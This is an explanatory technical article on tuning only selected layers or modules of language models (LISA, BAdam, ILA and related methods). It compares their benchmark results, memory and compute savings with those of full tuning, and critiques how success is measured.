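# Fine-tuning only selected layers of a language model to reproduce full alignment tuning

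## What does it mean to tune only some layers, and how is success measured?

Alignment tuning turns a pretrained language model, which only continues text, into an assistant that follows instructions and gives the answers people prefer. Most developers use full tuning, which updates every layer of the network. Partial tuning updates only a chosen or sampled set of layers and leaves the rest as they were after pretraining. This can reduce the memory and computing time needed for training. It can also help researchers study what alignment tuning changes, because if tuning a few layers is enough, the change may be narrower than an update to billions of weights suggests. Much of the evidence comes from open models of 1 to 70 billion parameters released in 2023 and 2024, such as Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, and may not carry over to the far more capable systems of 2026.

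### Layers and modules

These models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turn each token into a vector. In a typical 7-billion-parameter model, each vector is a list of 4,096 numbers and passes through a stack of 32 layers. Each layer contains an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network, which transforms each token's vector separately. Each part adds a correction to the vector it receives, so the vector becomes a running representation that every layer contributes to. The vector after layer ℓ is h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + f(h(ℓ−1)), where f stands for everything layer ℓ computes. After the last layer, an output head converts the result into a probability for each possible next token.

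A module is one weight matrix inside a layer. Llama 2 7B has seven per layer, four in attention (the query, key, value and output projections) and three in the feed-forward network. Some authors call a module a "layer". *Understanding Layer Significance in LLM Alignment* (Shi, Lu and colleagues, 2024) counts 225 "layers" in Llama 2 7B, which is 32 times 7 plus, presumably, the output head. Ten per cent of these "layers" is therefore about 22 matrices, which can lie anywhere in the stack, rather than three whole blocks. Authors also disagree about which end of the network is the "top", so the terms early, middle and late, counted from the input, are clearer.

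### Instruction tuning, preference tuning and LoRA

Instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), trains the model on example instructions paired with good answers. At each token of the answer, training adjusts the weights to make that token more probable. The datasets can be small. LIMA, a popular one, has 1,000 examples, while *LISA* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used about 52,000 conversations generated by GPT-4.

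Preference tuning uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, where a person or another model has marked one answer as better. The most common method is direct preference optimization (DPO). For each answer, it computes how much the log-probability has changed relative to an untouched copy of the starting model. If Δ₊ is the change for the better answer and Δ₋ is the change for the worse one, the loss is −log σ(β(Δ₊ − Δ₋)), where σ is the logistic function. The loss falls as the model shifts probability towards the better answer. A larger β makes the loss flatten after a smaller shift, which keeps the model closer to its starting point. Developers usually apply preference tuning after instruction tuning, when the model already behaves like an assistant, so the remaining gain can be small.

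Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes each pretrained matrix and trains a small addition to it. The addition is a scaled product of two thin matrices, Δθ = β·BA, where β is a scaling constant, B has r columns and A has r rows. The rank r sets the number of trainable parameters. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million entries, while a LoRA adapter of rank 128, the rank Pan and colleagues used for their 7-billion-parameter models, has about 1 million. LoRA usually puts adapters in every layer, so it is not in itself partial tuning. But it makes "full tuning" ambiguous, and a comparison has to state whether the reference model had all its weights updated or had LoRA adapters in all layers.

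### What freezing a layer saves

A frozen layer's weights stay unchanged during training, but the layer still takes part in the computation. Each training step has a forward pass, which runs the text through every layer and measures the error, and a backward pass, which calculates how to reduce it. *SmartFRZ* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) explains that freezing saves no computation in the forward pass, because later layers still need the frozen layer's output. In the backward pass, each layer normally computes a weight gradient, which tells the optimizer how to change the weights, and an activation gradient, which carries the error signal back to the previous layer. Freezing a layer always removes the need to compute its weight gradient, but its activation gradient can be skipped only if every earlier layer is frozen too.

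The computation needed for partial tuning therefore depends on the earliest trained layer. *Backpropagation as a Nilpotent Linear System* (2026) calculates that freezing the first k of L layers reduces the backward recursion for the error signal from 2L steps to exactly 2(L − k). In a 32-layer model, training only the last eight layers takes 16 backward steps instead of 64. Training only the first eight takes all 64, because the error signal must pass through layers 32 to 9 to reach layer 8.

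As a rough estimate, suppose the forward computation, the activation gradient and the weight gradient each take one unit of compute per layer. Updating all weights in a 32-layer model then takes 96 units, training only the last eight layers takes 48, and training only the first eight takes 72. LoRA avoids computing the large weight gradients, so training adapters takes about 64 units whether they are in all layers or only the first eight, and about 40 if they are only in the last eight.

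Freezing a layer can save memory even where it saves little time. *SlimFit* (2023) gives the example of a network of three linear layers with the middle one frozen. The error signal must still pass through the middle layer to reach the first, but the network no longer has to store the middle layer's input, which is needed only to compute that layer's weight gradient. Real transformer layers also contain non-linear steps, and the network must still store some of their values. The optimizer also uses less memory, because it keeps running statistics only for the weights it updates.

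When the frozen layers are all at the start of the model, their output for a given text never changes, so a training system can store it and also skip the forward pass through them, as *AutoFreeze* (2021) and *Egeria* (2022) proposed. The stored outputs take up a lot of space. In the *Egeria* tests on ResNet-50, an image model, they were 1.5 to 5.3 times the size of the input data.

A frozen layer's output can still change, because tuning an earlier layer changes the vectors the frozen layer receives. A small change to an early layer can alter what thirty later frozen layers compute.

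### Three ways of choosing the layers

In the simplest design, the experimenter picks a fixed set of layers before training and updates only those. Any change in the model's behaviour must then come from those layers, so this design is the cleanest test of whether a few layers form a sufficient set, meaning that training them alone reaches the full-tuning score.

A resampled set of layers changes during training. LISA, the best-known example, keeps the embedding table and output head trainable throughout and randomly selects a few of the layers between them to train, choosing again at regular intervals. This limits memory use because only a few layers are trainable at any moment, but many different layers may have changed by the end. A good result therefore shows that the layers don't all need to be trained at the same time, though it is weak evidence that training only a few of them would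 be enough.

One way to choose which modules to tune is to learn a score for each from data. Shi and colleagues first train LoRA adapters in all modules until the loss settles. They then freeze the adapters, multiply each module's change by a score between 0 and 1, and adjust the scores by gradient descent to keep the loss low. They treat modules with low final scores as unimportant and freeze them in a new training run. The drawback is that the method has to tune every module first to find out which ones to leave out. Shi and colleagues reduce this extra training by stopping the first stage early, and find that 25 to 50 per cent of the training run is enough to produce a stable ranking.

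Training fewer layers also means training fewer parameters, whichever design an experimenter uses. Only a matched-parameter comparison, which varies the layers while holding the number of trained parameters fixed, can separate the two effects.

### The recovered share

A raw score says little about partial tuning unless the reader also knows where the model started and where full tuning would have taken it. The recovered share combines the three:

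recovered share = (partial score − starting score) / (full-tuning score − starting score)

In a hypothetical example, a model scores 3.0 before tuning, 5.0 after full tuning and 4.6 after partial tuning. Full tuning gained 2.0 points and partial tuning 1.6, so the recovered share is 1.6/2.0, or 0.8. A share above 1 means partial tuning did better than full tuning.

The share is unreliable when the gain from full tuning is small. An error of 0.1 in the partial score shifts the share by 0.1 divided by that gain, or 0.05 in the invented example. If full tuning had reached only 3.2, the same error would shift the share by 0.5, and a true value of 0.8 could be measured as anything from 0.3 to 1.3. Gains that small do occur. Pan and colleagues measured Mistral 7B on MT-Bench, a ten-point scale for chat answers, and it scored 4.32 before tuning, 4.64 with all weights updated, and 4.41 with LoRA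 in all layers. An error of 0.1 shifts the share by about 0.3 if the reference is full tuning and by 1.1 if it is LoRA.

The recovered share isn't meaningful when full tuning lowers the score, so in such cases it is better to compare the raw scores. On MMLU, a test of knowledge, Llama 2 7B scored 45.87 before tuning, 45.66 after an update of all weights and 46.21 after partial tuning with LISA. The formula gives LISA a recovered share of −1.6, even though its score was the highest of the three.

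### The measures

MT-Bench, introduced in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), is the usual benchmark for chat. It has 80 two-turn questions in eight categories, including writing, roleplay, maths and coding. In one, the model must write a travel blog post about Hawaii and then rewrite it so that every sentence starts with the letter A. GPT-4 grades each turn out of 10, and the score is the average of the 160 grades. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with expert human graders on 85 per cent of comparisons, while the humans agreed with each other on 81 per cent. With ties included, both rates fall to between 59 and 67 per cent.

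MT-Bench scores rise sharply with alignment tuning, perhaps too easily. Training on 3,000 selected conversations raised LLaMA 7B from 2.74 to 5.95, while a dataset 77 times larger brought it only to 6.00. Zheng and colleagues interpret this as evidence that a small dataset can quickly teach a style that GPT-4, the benchmark's judge, prefers. A high recovered share on MT-Bench may therefore show that partial tuning reproduced an assistant's style, but it is weaker evidence of correctness, because GPT-4 accepted wrong answers to maths questions in 14 of 20 cases in one test with the default grading prompt. The benchmark's creators also acknowledge that it largely leaves out safety.

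AlpacaEval 2 compares a model's answers to 805 single instructions with those of GPT-4 Turbo, and a GPT-4 Turbo judge estimates how often the model's answer wins. The judge favours long answers. When Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, prompted GPT-4 Turbo to be concise or detailed, its win rate ranged from 22.9 to 64.3 per cent. To correct for this, they fitted a logistic regression that predicts the judge's verdict from the model's identity, the instruction's difficulty and the difference in length, then set the length difference to zero. This narrowed the range to 41.9–51.6 per cent. The correction matters for preference tuning because the biggest falls in rank after it were among open models trained on human preferences. Differences between small models are still hard to measure because the baseline is so much stronger than they are. Alpaca 7B,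 for example, wins 5.9 per cent after the correction, which leaves little room to separate models near that level.

Arena-Hard uses 500 harder prompts, mostly technical problems in English, which Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) filtered from 200,000 real user prompts in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*. A model judge compares each answer with a GPT-4 answer twice, once in each order. In their test on 20 well-known models, Arena-Hard separated 87.4 per cent of the pairs with non-overlapping confidence intervals, compared with 83.2 per cent for length-controlled AlpacaEval and 22.6 per cent for MT-Bench. A tie on MT-Bench between partial and full tuning is therefore weak evidence that the two models are equally good. Arena-Hard is narrower, since it has no second turns and few everyday requests.

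IFEval needs no judge because a program can check whether a response follows each instruction. In *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) collected 25 types of such instructions, such as "write in more than 400 words", and built around 500 prompts from them (541 by the count in the *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024)). IFEval reports strict and lenient accuracy, each computed per prompt and per instruction. It measures only whether a model follows explicit constraints, so a dull or mistaken answer of the right length can pass. In *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026), training on selected subsets of the data improved knowledge and answer quality, but training on the full dataset still gave better IFEval results.

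MMLU, with 14,079 questions across 57 subjects, and GSM8K, with 1,319 school-level maths word problems for testing, measure a model's knowledge and reasoning. Partial-tuning experiments use them mainly to detect damage, because tuning that makes a model pleasant to talk to may do little to raise these scores. Tuning LLaMA 7B on 3,000 conversations, for example, more than doubled its MT-Bench score but raised its MMLU score only from 35.2 to 37.3. Some researchers also train on GSM8K's own 7,473 training problems, and a gain on the test then reflects newly learned maths skill more than alignment. At a score near 46 per cent, the sampling error on MMLU is about ±0.8 points, several times the change that full tuning produced in Llama 2 7B.

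### How noisy model-judged scores are

In *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026), five models answered MT-Bench and then each graded all the answers. With one answer per question, the 95 per cent intervals ran from ±0.06 to ±0.27, and the widest was for Qwen 2.5 7B, the model closest in size to those in most partial-tuning work. Some of that width comes from differences in question difficulty, and that part shrinks when two versions of a model answer the same 80 questions. The choice of judge matters more, since Qwen scored 5.99 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge and 8.39 with Llama 3.3 70B.

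The recovered share depends on the differences between scores, not their overall level, and those differences change with the judge. Llama 3.3 70B led Qwen by 1.42 points when Gemini 3 Flash graded them and by 0.32 when Llama did, but trailed it by 0.15 when Qwen did. MT-Bench scores from papers with different judges are therefore not comparable, and a gap of 0.1 or 0.2 within one paper may be due to chance unless the experimenters repeated the run.

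Scores can vary widely between runs of the same evaluation. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) reports scores from 57.9 to 76.8 per cent across 23 runs of one unchanged configuration on a 95-task benchmark with a model as judge. Those tasks involve calling software tools, so their scores may vary more than scores for chat. Shi and colleagues average their MT-Bench results over three runs, which reduces the variation but does not remove the effect of the judge's preferences.

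## How does LISA train a few layers at a time, and does it match full tuning?

LISA (layerwise importance sampled AdamW) trains a few layers at a time and redraws them at regular intervals. AdamW is the usual optimizer for language models. In the developers' own tests, LISA matched or beat full tuning on MT-Bench while using about as much memory as LoRA. On school maths, it recovered only about half of full tuning's gain. Because the drawn layers keep changing, roughly half the network has changed by the end of a run, so these scores don't show that changing only two layers is enough.

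### From LoRA's weight norms to a sampling rule

Pan and colleagues began by comparing LoRA with full tuning of all weights. They trained GPT-2 and Llama 2 7B both ways on Alpaca-GPT4, the set of about 52,000 conversations mentioned earlier, and recorded the average size of each layer's weights over the T steps of training:

w(ℓ) = (1/T) Σₜ ‖θₜ(ℓ)‖₂

Here θₜ(ℓ) stands for the weights of layer ℓ after step t, and ‖·‖₂ is their norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The comparison also counted as layers the embedding table, which stores a starting vector for every token, and the output head. Under LoRA, one or both of these had much larger norms than the transformer layers between them, often by a factor of hundreds. No such gap stood out under full tuning.

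They took the norms as a sign of which layers matter, and looked for a way to give full-size weight matrices the same emphasis. One option would be a separate learning rate for each layer. They chose to train each layer only part of the time. If a layer trains with probability p at learning rate η, its average learning rate over the run is pη, so a low probability works like a low learning rate. The probability they derived is

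p(ℓ) = w̃(ℓ) / w(ℓ)

where w̃(ℓ) is the layer's norm under LoRA and w(ℓ) its norm under full tuning. They then simplified this heavily. The embedding table and output head get a probability of 1, and each of the N transformer layers gets γ/N, where γ is the number of layers to train at a time. To put a firm limit on memory, the final algorithm draws exactly γ layers each time:

1. Freeze everything except the embedding table and the output head.
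2. Draw γ transformer layers at random and unfreeze them.
3. Run AdamW for K steps.
4. Return to the first step, until training has run for T steps.

The main tests used K = 10, with γ = 2 for models with up to 7 billion parameters and γ = 4 for Llama 2 70B. With γ = 2, LISA trains about a tenth of Llama 2 7B's parameters at any moment, roughly twice as many as a rank-128 LoRA.

### Do the norms justify the rule?

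Weight norms are weak evidence of which layers matter. A norm measures how large the weights are, but the effect of training would show in how far they moved from their pretrained values. The LoRA norms also may not measure the same thing in every part of the model. A LoRA model's effective weights are the pretrained weights plus a small addition, so their norm should stay close to the norm under full tuning, and the gap between the embedding table and the layers should be similar under both methods. It wasn't, probably because the LoRA figures include only the small adapters inside the transformer layers but the complete matrix for the embedding table. If so, the gap of hundreds comes from how LoRA works and doesn't show which layers matter.

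Imitating LoRA is also an odd goal for a method meant to outperform it. LoRA scored below full tuning on MT-Bench for all four models in the LISA tests.

LISA's final rule makes little use of the measured norms. It gives every transformer layer the same chance of selection, though Pan and colleagues acknowledge that uniform sampling may not be the best strategy. The norms influence only the decision to train the embedding table and output head at every step. BAdam, a similar method described below, freezes both and still scores about as well as full tuning.

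The name is a little misleading too. Ordinary importance sampling divides each drawn term by its probability, so that the average is the same as without sampling. LISA makes no such correction, so the case for it has to rest on its scores. Its learning rate in the main tests was 5×10⁻⁵, ten times the rate for full tuning. The embedding table and output head trained at that rate throughout. Each transformer layer of a 7-billion-parameter model was active a sixteenth of the time, so its average rate was about 3×10⁻⁶, or 0.6 times the rate for full tuning.

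### MT-Bench scores against full tuning

Pan and colleagues tuned four models for one pass through Alpaca-GPT4 and graded them on MT-Bench. Full tuning here means updating all weights. The recovered shares are calculated from their scores.

| Model | Before tuning | LoRA in all layers | LISA | Full tuning | LISA's recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 1.25 | 1.90 | 2.57 | 2.21 | 1.38 |
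| Mistral 7B | 4.32 | 4.41 | 4.85 | 4.64 | 1.66 |
| Llama 2 7B | 3.29 | 4.45 | 4.94 | 4.75 | 1.13 |
| Llama 2 70B | 5.19 | 6.10 | 6.72 | 6.25 | 1.44 |

LISA scored higher than full tuning on all four models, which its developers attribute to a regularizing effect similar to dropout. The margins on the three smaller models are small, and the ranges overlap. Llama 2 7B, for example, scored 4.94 ± 0.14 with LISA and 4.75 ± 0.16 with full tuning. The gap on the 70B model is wider, at 0.47, but its scores are averages over three seeds reported without a range. The developers also searched more settings for LISA. They tried five learning rates for full tuning, and for LISA they also varied the sampling period and number of layers. The safest conclusion is that LISA matched full tuning on this benchmark.

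Much of LISA's lead comes from writing, one of the eight categories. Without that category, the lead would shrink from 0.19 to 0.08 on Llama 2 7B, from 0.21 to 0.05 on Mistral 7B and from 0.47 to 0.29 on Llama 2 70B. Part of the lead on the 70B model exists because full tuning lowered the writing score from 7.77 to 6.45, while LISA raised it to 8.18.

Pan and colleagues suggest that LISA beats LoRA mainly on tasks that depend on memorization, such as writing and humanities questions, and that the two are closer on reasoning tasks such as code and maths. Their 70B results don't fit this pattern well. LISA's largest lead over LoRA was in coding, 4.45 against 3.15, while its lead in humanities was only 0.35.

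### Knowledge and maths

On tests of knowledge and common sense, full tuning changed the scores too little for the share of its gain that LISA recovered to mean much. On AGIEval, a collection of questions from human exams, that share was 0.28 for Llama 2 7B and 2.32 for Mistral 7B, but full tuning had added less than 1.5 percentage points to either model's score.

LISA fell clearly short of full tuning on maths. Pan and colleagues trained Llama 2 70B on the GSM8K training problems and tested it on the rest. Accuracy rose from 54.8 per cent to 67.1 with full tuning, 61.1 with LISA and 59.4 with LoRA. LISA recovered 6.3/12.3, or 0.51, of full tuning's gain, and LoRA recovered 0.37. The six-point gap between LISA and full tuning is about 79 test problems, which is unlikely to be due to chance. LISA did at least as well as full tuning on PubMedQA, a set of medical research questions, where accuracy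 rose from 83.0 per cent to 91.6 with LISA and 90.8 with full tuning.

One experiment on Llama 2 7B suggests that training four layers at a time may be too little for learning a new skill. After continued pretraining on 1.5 billion tokens of mathematical text and then training on GSM8K, accuracy rose from 14.40 to 22.21 per cent with both LISA and full tuning. LISA needed about eight layers at a time to match full tuning, and it did better with 16.

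Without the extra mathematical text, LISA did little to improve the 7B model's GSM8K accuracy. Across 16 combinations of γ and learning rate, accuracy ranged from 11.29 to 16.57 per cent, compared with 14.40 for the untuned model. The best result came from training 16 layers at a time with the lowest learning rate. Sampling error at this level is about ±2 points, so most of the combinations are indistinguishable from the untuned model.

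### Memory and speed

LISA saves about as much memory as LoRA. With one example per batch, Pan and colleagues measured a peak of 59 GB for full tuning of Llama 2 7B, 23 GB for LoRA of rank 128, and 23 GB for LISA with two layers at a time. Training four layers at a time raised LISA's peak to 24 GB. Full tuning of Llama 2 70B ran out of memory on four 80 GB GPUs, while LISA peaked at 75 GB with two layers and 79 GB with four. LoRA of rank 128 also peaked at 79 GB.

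A LISA step on Llama 2 7B was almost 2.9 times as fast as a full-tuning step and about 1.5 times as fast as a LoRA step. Little of this speed-up comes from skipping part of the backward pass, because the embedding table sits before the first layer and always trains, so the error signal has to travel through all 32 layers at every step. By the rough count in the previous section, LISA needs about 66 units of compute and full tuning needs 96, which would make LISA only 1.45 times as fast. Pan and colleagues also found that the forward pass ran much faster when memory use fell, so the full speed-up probably depends on the hardware.

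### How many layers LISA changes

LISA trains only two layers of a 7-billion-parameter model at a time, but the number it has changed grows as the draws go on. If each draw picks γ of N layers at random, the expected number of different layers after n draws is

N × (1 − (1 − γ/N)ⁿ)

With two of 32 layers drawn at a time, about 15 different layers have been trained after 10 draws and about 31 after 50. The main runs lasted 122 training steps and drew new layers every 10 steps, so they made 12 or 13 draws and changed about 17 or 18 of the 32 layers. If the 70B run was equally long, it changed about 37 to 39 of its 80 layers.

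Which layers those were seems to matter little. Pan and colleagues repeated the training with three random seeds for the draws, and Llama 2 7B scored 4.94, 4.92 and 4.89. Mistral 7B scored 4.85, 4.82 and 4.82. Two runs that each change about half the layers at random will share only some of them, so the scores are a sign that many different halves of the network work about equally well. (The main results for both models are those of the first seed, the highest of the three, though the difference is tiny.)

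### Fixed layers against resampled layers

The developers also varied K, the number of steps between draws. One setting, K = T, draws layers only once, at the start, so it trains a fixed set. The table gives their MT-Bench scores for Llama 2 7B at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, with the expected number of changed layers calculated from the formula.

| Steps between draws (K) | Draws | Layers changed, γ = 2 | Score, γ = 2 | Layers changed, γ = 8 | Score, γ = 8 |
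|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 122 | 32 | 4.86 | 32 | 4.94 |
| 5 | 25 | 26 | 4.91 | 32 | 5.11 |
| 25 | 5 | 9 | 4.88 | 24 | 5.01 |
| 122 | 1 | 2 | 4.64 | 8 | 4.73 |

The single draw gave the lowest score in both columns, and the same happened on TinyLlama. Pan and colleagues also found lower scores with fixed layers in a separate test. They ran LISA on Llama 2 7B three times with a random pair of layers that stayed fixed throughout, and scored 4.62, 4.60 and 4.67, about 0.3 points below the 4.94 they got with resampling.

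The fixed runs recovered about 90% of full tuning's gain, but the two layers may have contributed none of it. When the developers froze every transformer layer and trained only the embedding table and output head, Llama 2 7B scored 4.63 ± 0.35, the same as the average of the three runs with a fixed pair of layers. This method recovered 97% of full tuning's gain on TinyLlama and 59% on Mistral 7B. Most of the MT-Bench gain in these experiments therefore came without training any transformer layer, and LISA adds only 0.3 to 0.4 points, which is not much larger than the measurement error.

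Training the same eight layers throughout, along with the embedding table and output head, gave a score of 4.73 on MT-Bench, compared with 4.75 for full tuning. Training these parts was nearly enough to match full tuning on that benchmark, though the evidence is a single score.

The table also allows a rough comparison between training layers together and training them in turn. Training eight fixed layers together scored 4.73, and training about nine layers, two at a time, scored 4.88. Both runs changed nearly the same number of layers, so the small difference, if real, must have another cause. With γ = 2, changing all 32 layers instead of about nine did not change the score.

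Pan and colleagues conclude from their ablation that more layers and a longer sampling period K give better performance. Their scores do improve with more layers, but lengthening the sampling period helps only from K = 1 to K = 5, after which scores fall.

### BAdam, which trains every layer in turn

*BAdam* (Luo, Yu and Li, 2024) takes the same idea further. It divides the model into blocks, in practice the transformer layers, and trains one block at a time while the others keep their latest values. This is called block coordinate descent. Each block gets K = 100 steps of Adam, an optimizer that scales each weight's update using running averages of its past gradients. BAdam then deletes these averages and moves to the next block, in a random order that changes with every pass through the model. The embedding table and output head stay frozen.

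BAdam trains every layer. At 16 examples per step, one epoch (a pass through the data) of Alpaca-GPT4 takes 3,250 steps, and cycling through all 32 layers takes 3,200, so each of the three epochs trains every layer about once. Results with BAdam can therefore show whether layers can be trained separately, but not that some of them are unnecessary.

Freezing the embedding table also lets BAdam save time that LISA can't, because the error signal travels back only as far as the active layer. On average, it passes through (D + 1)/2 of the model's D layers, or 16.5 of 32 (52 per cent). The measured times agree closely with this. The backward pass on Llama 3 8B took 1.74 hours per epoch with BAdam and 3.20 with LoRA. BAdam also fitted the model on a single 24 GB graphics card, whereas Luo and colleagues estimate that full tuning with Adam would need more than 144 GB.

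The comparison with full tuning of all transformer layers depends on the model and on how one reads the scores. Before tuning, Llama 2 7B scored 3.93 on MT-Bench. (Pan and colleagues had measured 3.29 for the same model, another reason not to compare scores between papers.) At a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, the scores after each epoch were:

| Llama 2 7B | Epoch 1 | Epoch 2 | Epoch 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
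| Full tuning with Adam | 4.41 | 4.73 | 5.16 | 4.76 |
| BAdam | 4.79 | 5.21 | 4.87 | 4.96 |

Luo and colleagues emphasise the average over epochs, on which BAdam's recovered share is 1.24. That average favours methods that improve early, and after the third epoch the share is 0.76. At the lower learning rate of 10⁻⁶, it is 0.91 on the average and 0.79 at the end. BAdam did better on Llama 3 8B, where it raised the score from 5.46 to 6.67, while full tuning reached 6.29. That comparison uses only the lower learning rate, because full tuning at the higher one overfitted and scored below the untuned model.

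BAdam has a similar weakness in maths to LISA. Luo and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on MathInstruct, a set of 260,000 maths problems with solutions, and tested it on six benchmarks. The average score rose from 28.2 to 44.4 with BAdam and to 44.1 with full tuning. On GSM8K, however, BAdam reached 48.1 per cent and full tuning 54.5, a recovered share of 0.78. On the harder MATH benchmark, the share was 0.52. BAdam made up the difference on multiple-choice questions, such as those from the SAT. They also trained a 70-billion-parameter model with BAdam but not with full tuning, so the recovered share can't be calculated at that size.

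Training the blocks from first to last, last to first, or in random order led to nearly the same training loss, as did values of K from 10 to 200. Luo and colleagues warn that the best K may differ between models. They recommend 50 to 100 steps per block because Adam may need that many to make progress, but too many could overfit one block before the others have trained.

In LISA's ablation, training only the embedding table and output head recovered about 90% of full tuning's MT-Bench gain on Llama 2 7B. BAdam trained everything except those two parts and recovered about 80% by the last epoch, and more on average. The experiments differ in their settings, but they suggest that two non-overlapping sets of weights can each produce most of the gain.

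There is little evidence that either method works for alignment tuning beyond instruction tuning. Luo and colleagues leave preference tuning to future work, and Pan and colleagues tested their method on instruction tuning, maths and medical questions.

### Convergence proofs and later methods

Pan and colleagues prove a theorem about LISA that assumes bounded gradients and a convex loss. A convex loss is shaped like a bowl, so any point where the slope is zero is a lowest point. Under these assumptions, the average gap between the loss and its minimum over T training steps shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. The loss of a transformer is not convex, so the theorem gives no guarantee for the models they trained. Even if it did apply, it wouldn't explain the benchmark results, because a low training loss doesn't guarantee a good MT-Bench score.

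The proof for BAdam drops the convexity assumption and requires the loss to be smooth and its gradients to stay bounded during training. It shows that each pass through the blocks lowers the loss until the gradient is close to zero, where the loss may still be well above its minimum. But the proof assumes exact gradients, computed over the whole dataset at every step, while real training estimates them from small batches.

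*MISA* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) closes this gap and samples individual modules, with unequal probabilities, instead of whole layers. Liu and colleagues object that methods such as LISA treat a layer as a unit although its modules differ in importance, and that sampling whole layers saves only a limited amount of memory. They prove that their sampling gives gradient estimates with less variance than sampling layers does, and that training converges at a rate of 1/√K, where K is here the total number of steps, for non-convex losses and small-batch gradients.

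In *Outlier-weighed Layerwise Sampling for LLM Fine-tuning*, Li, Yin and colleagues (2025) replace LISA's uniform sampling of layers with sampling that favours layers containing more outliers (unusually large values). They report gains of up to 10 per cent on MT-Bench and 3 per cent on MMLU, and fit a 7-billion-parameter model into 21 GB. If the 10 per cent is relative, a model that scores 5 would gain about half a point, which is more than the gap between LISA and full tuning on any model in the original LISA tests.

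The developers of each method produced these results and also chose the baseline settings. BAdam is the closest thing to outside support for LISA, since a different group got similar MT-Bench results by training one layer at a time, but it does not test LISA itself.

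## How few layers are enough for instruction following?

LISA and BAdam train a small part of the network at a time but end up changing most of it, so they don't show how small a fixed set of trained weights can be. Shi and colleagues tested this on Mistral 7B by ranking its modules and tuning only the highest-ranked ones. Tuning the top 30 per cent matched the MT-Bench score of applying LoRA to all modules, and tuning the top 10 per cent scored about 0.3 points lower. These percentages refer to weight matrices, not transformer blocks, and the experiment did not include randomly chosen modules or the untuned model for comparison.

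### How the ranking works

Shi and colleagues call their method ILA, for identifying the important layers in alignment. It trains LoRA adapters of rank 32 in every module until the loss changes by less than a small amount ε per step, then freezes them and learns a score sᵢ for each module i, which sets the module's weights to

θᵢ = θᵢ(0) + β·σ(sᵢ)·BᵢAᵢ

Here θᵢ(0) is the pretrained matrix, β·BᵢAᵢ is the change LoRA made to it, and the logistic function σ turns the score into a number between 0 and 1. At 1 the module keeps the full LoRA change, and at 0 it uses only its pretrained weights. Learning the scores takes 128 batches, which is about 11 minutes for Llama 2 7B.

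The chain rule shows what moves a score:

∂L/∂sᵢ = β·σ(sᵢ)·(1 − σ(sᵢ))·⟨Gᵢ, BᵢAᵢ⟩

Gᵢ is the gradient of the loss L with respect to the module's weights, and the angle brackets denote the sum of the products of the two matrices' matching entries. A module's score rises when moving it further in the direction LoRA already took would lower the loss. The score therefore describes the module's part in a run where every module changed together. Finding out what it could do with most of the others frozen requires a new training run, because the modules still being trained might learn something different.

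Shi and colleagues also compute importance more loosely than they define it. Their definition uses the on/off mask that gives the lowest loss with only a limited number of modules switched on. Their computation drops this limit, so a module's score falls only if shrinking that module's change lowers the loss.

Like Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B has 225 modules by this count. The top 30 per cent is about 68 modules, or two per layer if spread evenly, so every layer could still be training. Those 68 modules could hold from about 14 to 48 per cent of the adapter parameters, because adapters on the feed-forward matrices are more than three times the size of those on the key and value projections.

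### Tuning the top 10, 20 and 30 per cent

Shi and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on No Robots, a set of 10,000 instructions and answers written by skilled annotators. The 2024 version of their paper used GPT-4 as the MT-Bench judge, and a later revision used GPT-4o. The MMLU scores in the two versions agree, so the trained models are probably the same and only the grading changed.

| Modules tuned with LoRA | Number of modules | MT-Bench, GPT-4 judge | MT-Bench, GPT-4o judge | MMLU |
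|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 22 | 5.08 | 4.39 | 62.09 |
| Top 20% | 45 | 5.23 | 4.53 | 61.83 |
| Top 30% | 68 | 5.37 | 4.75 | 61.89 |
| Top 75% | 169 | 5.42 | 4.87 | 62.14 |
| All | 225 | 5.35 | 4.68 | 61.95 |

Both judges ranked the five models in the same order. The shortfall from tuning only 10 per cent of modules is 0.27 with one judge and 0.29 with the other, which is at the upper end of the usual error for MT-Bench. The difference between tuning 30 per cent and tuning all modules is too small to interpret. Thirty per cent is the smallest share tested that did as well as tuning everything, but the score keeps rising up to 75 per cent, so the results don't show a threshold there.

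MMLU scores barely changed, as expected for a test of knowledge from pretraining. HellaSwag, which asks a model to pick the most plausible continuation of a short passage, fell slightly when the smallest shares of modules were tuned, from 62.90 with all modules to 61.94 with the top 10 per cent.

### The untuned score and the random control

The recovered share needs the untuned model's score, and Shi and colleagues do not give one. Pan and colleagues measured 4.32 for untuned Mistral 7B, but with their own evaluation setup, and published baselines for the same model can differ by more than half a point. The choice of baseline changes the result a lot:

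| Assumed untuned score | Recovered share, top 10% | Top 20% | Top 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.32 | 0.19 | 0.58 | 1.19 |
| 3.00 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 1.04 |

Tuning 10 per cent of the modules could have produced most of the gain from full tuning or almost none of it. Tuning 30 per cent produced more than the full gain either way.

The experiment also has no control with randomly chosen modules at these small shares. Shi and colleagues compared their ranking with random and position-based choices only when freezing about a quarter of the modules. Without a comparison to a random 30 per cent, it isn't clear whether the ranking found the right modules or whether most sets of 68 would work as well.

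The closest substitute for a random choice of modules is a test that tuned Mistral 7B using the ranking from Llama 2 7B, which applies directly because the two models have the same layout of modules. Tuning all of Mistral's modules scored 4.68. Tuning the top 30 per cent scored 4.60 with Llama's ranking and 4.75 with Mistral's own, and tuning the top 75 per cent scored 4.72 and 4.87 respectively. Llama's ranking lowered the score by 0.15 each time, but the result was never more than 0.08 below tuning everything. A random choice might do worse, because Llama's ranking partly agrees with Mistral's.

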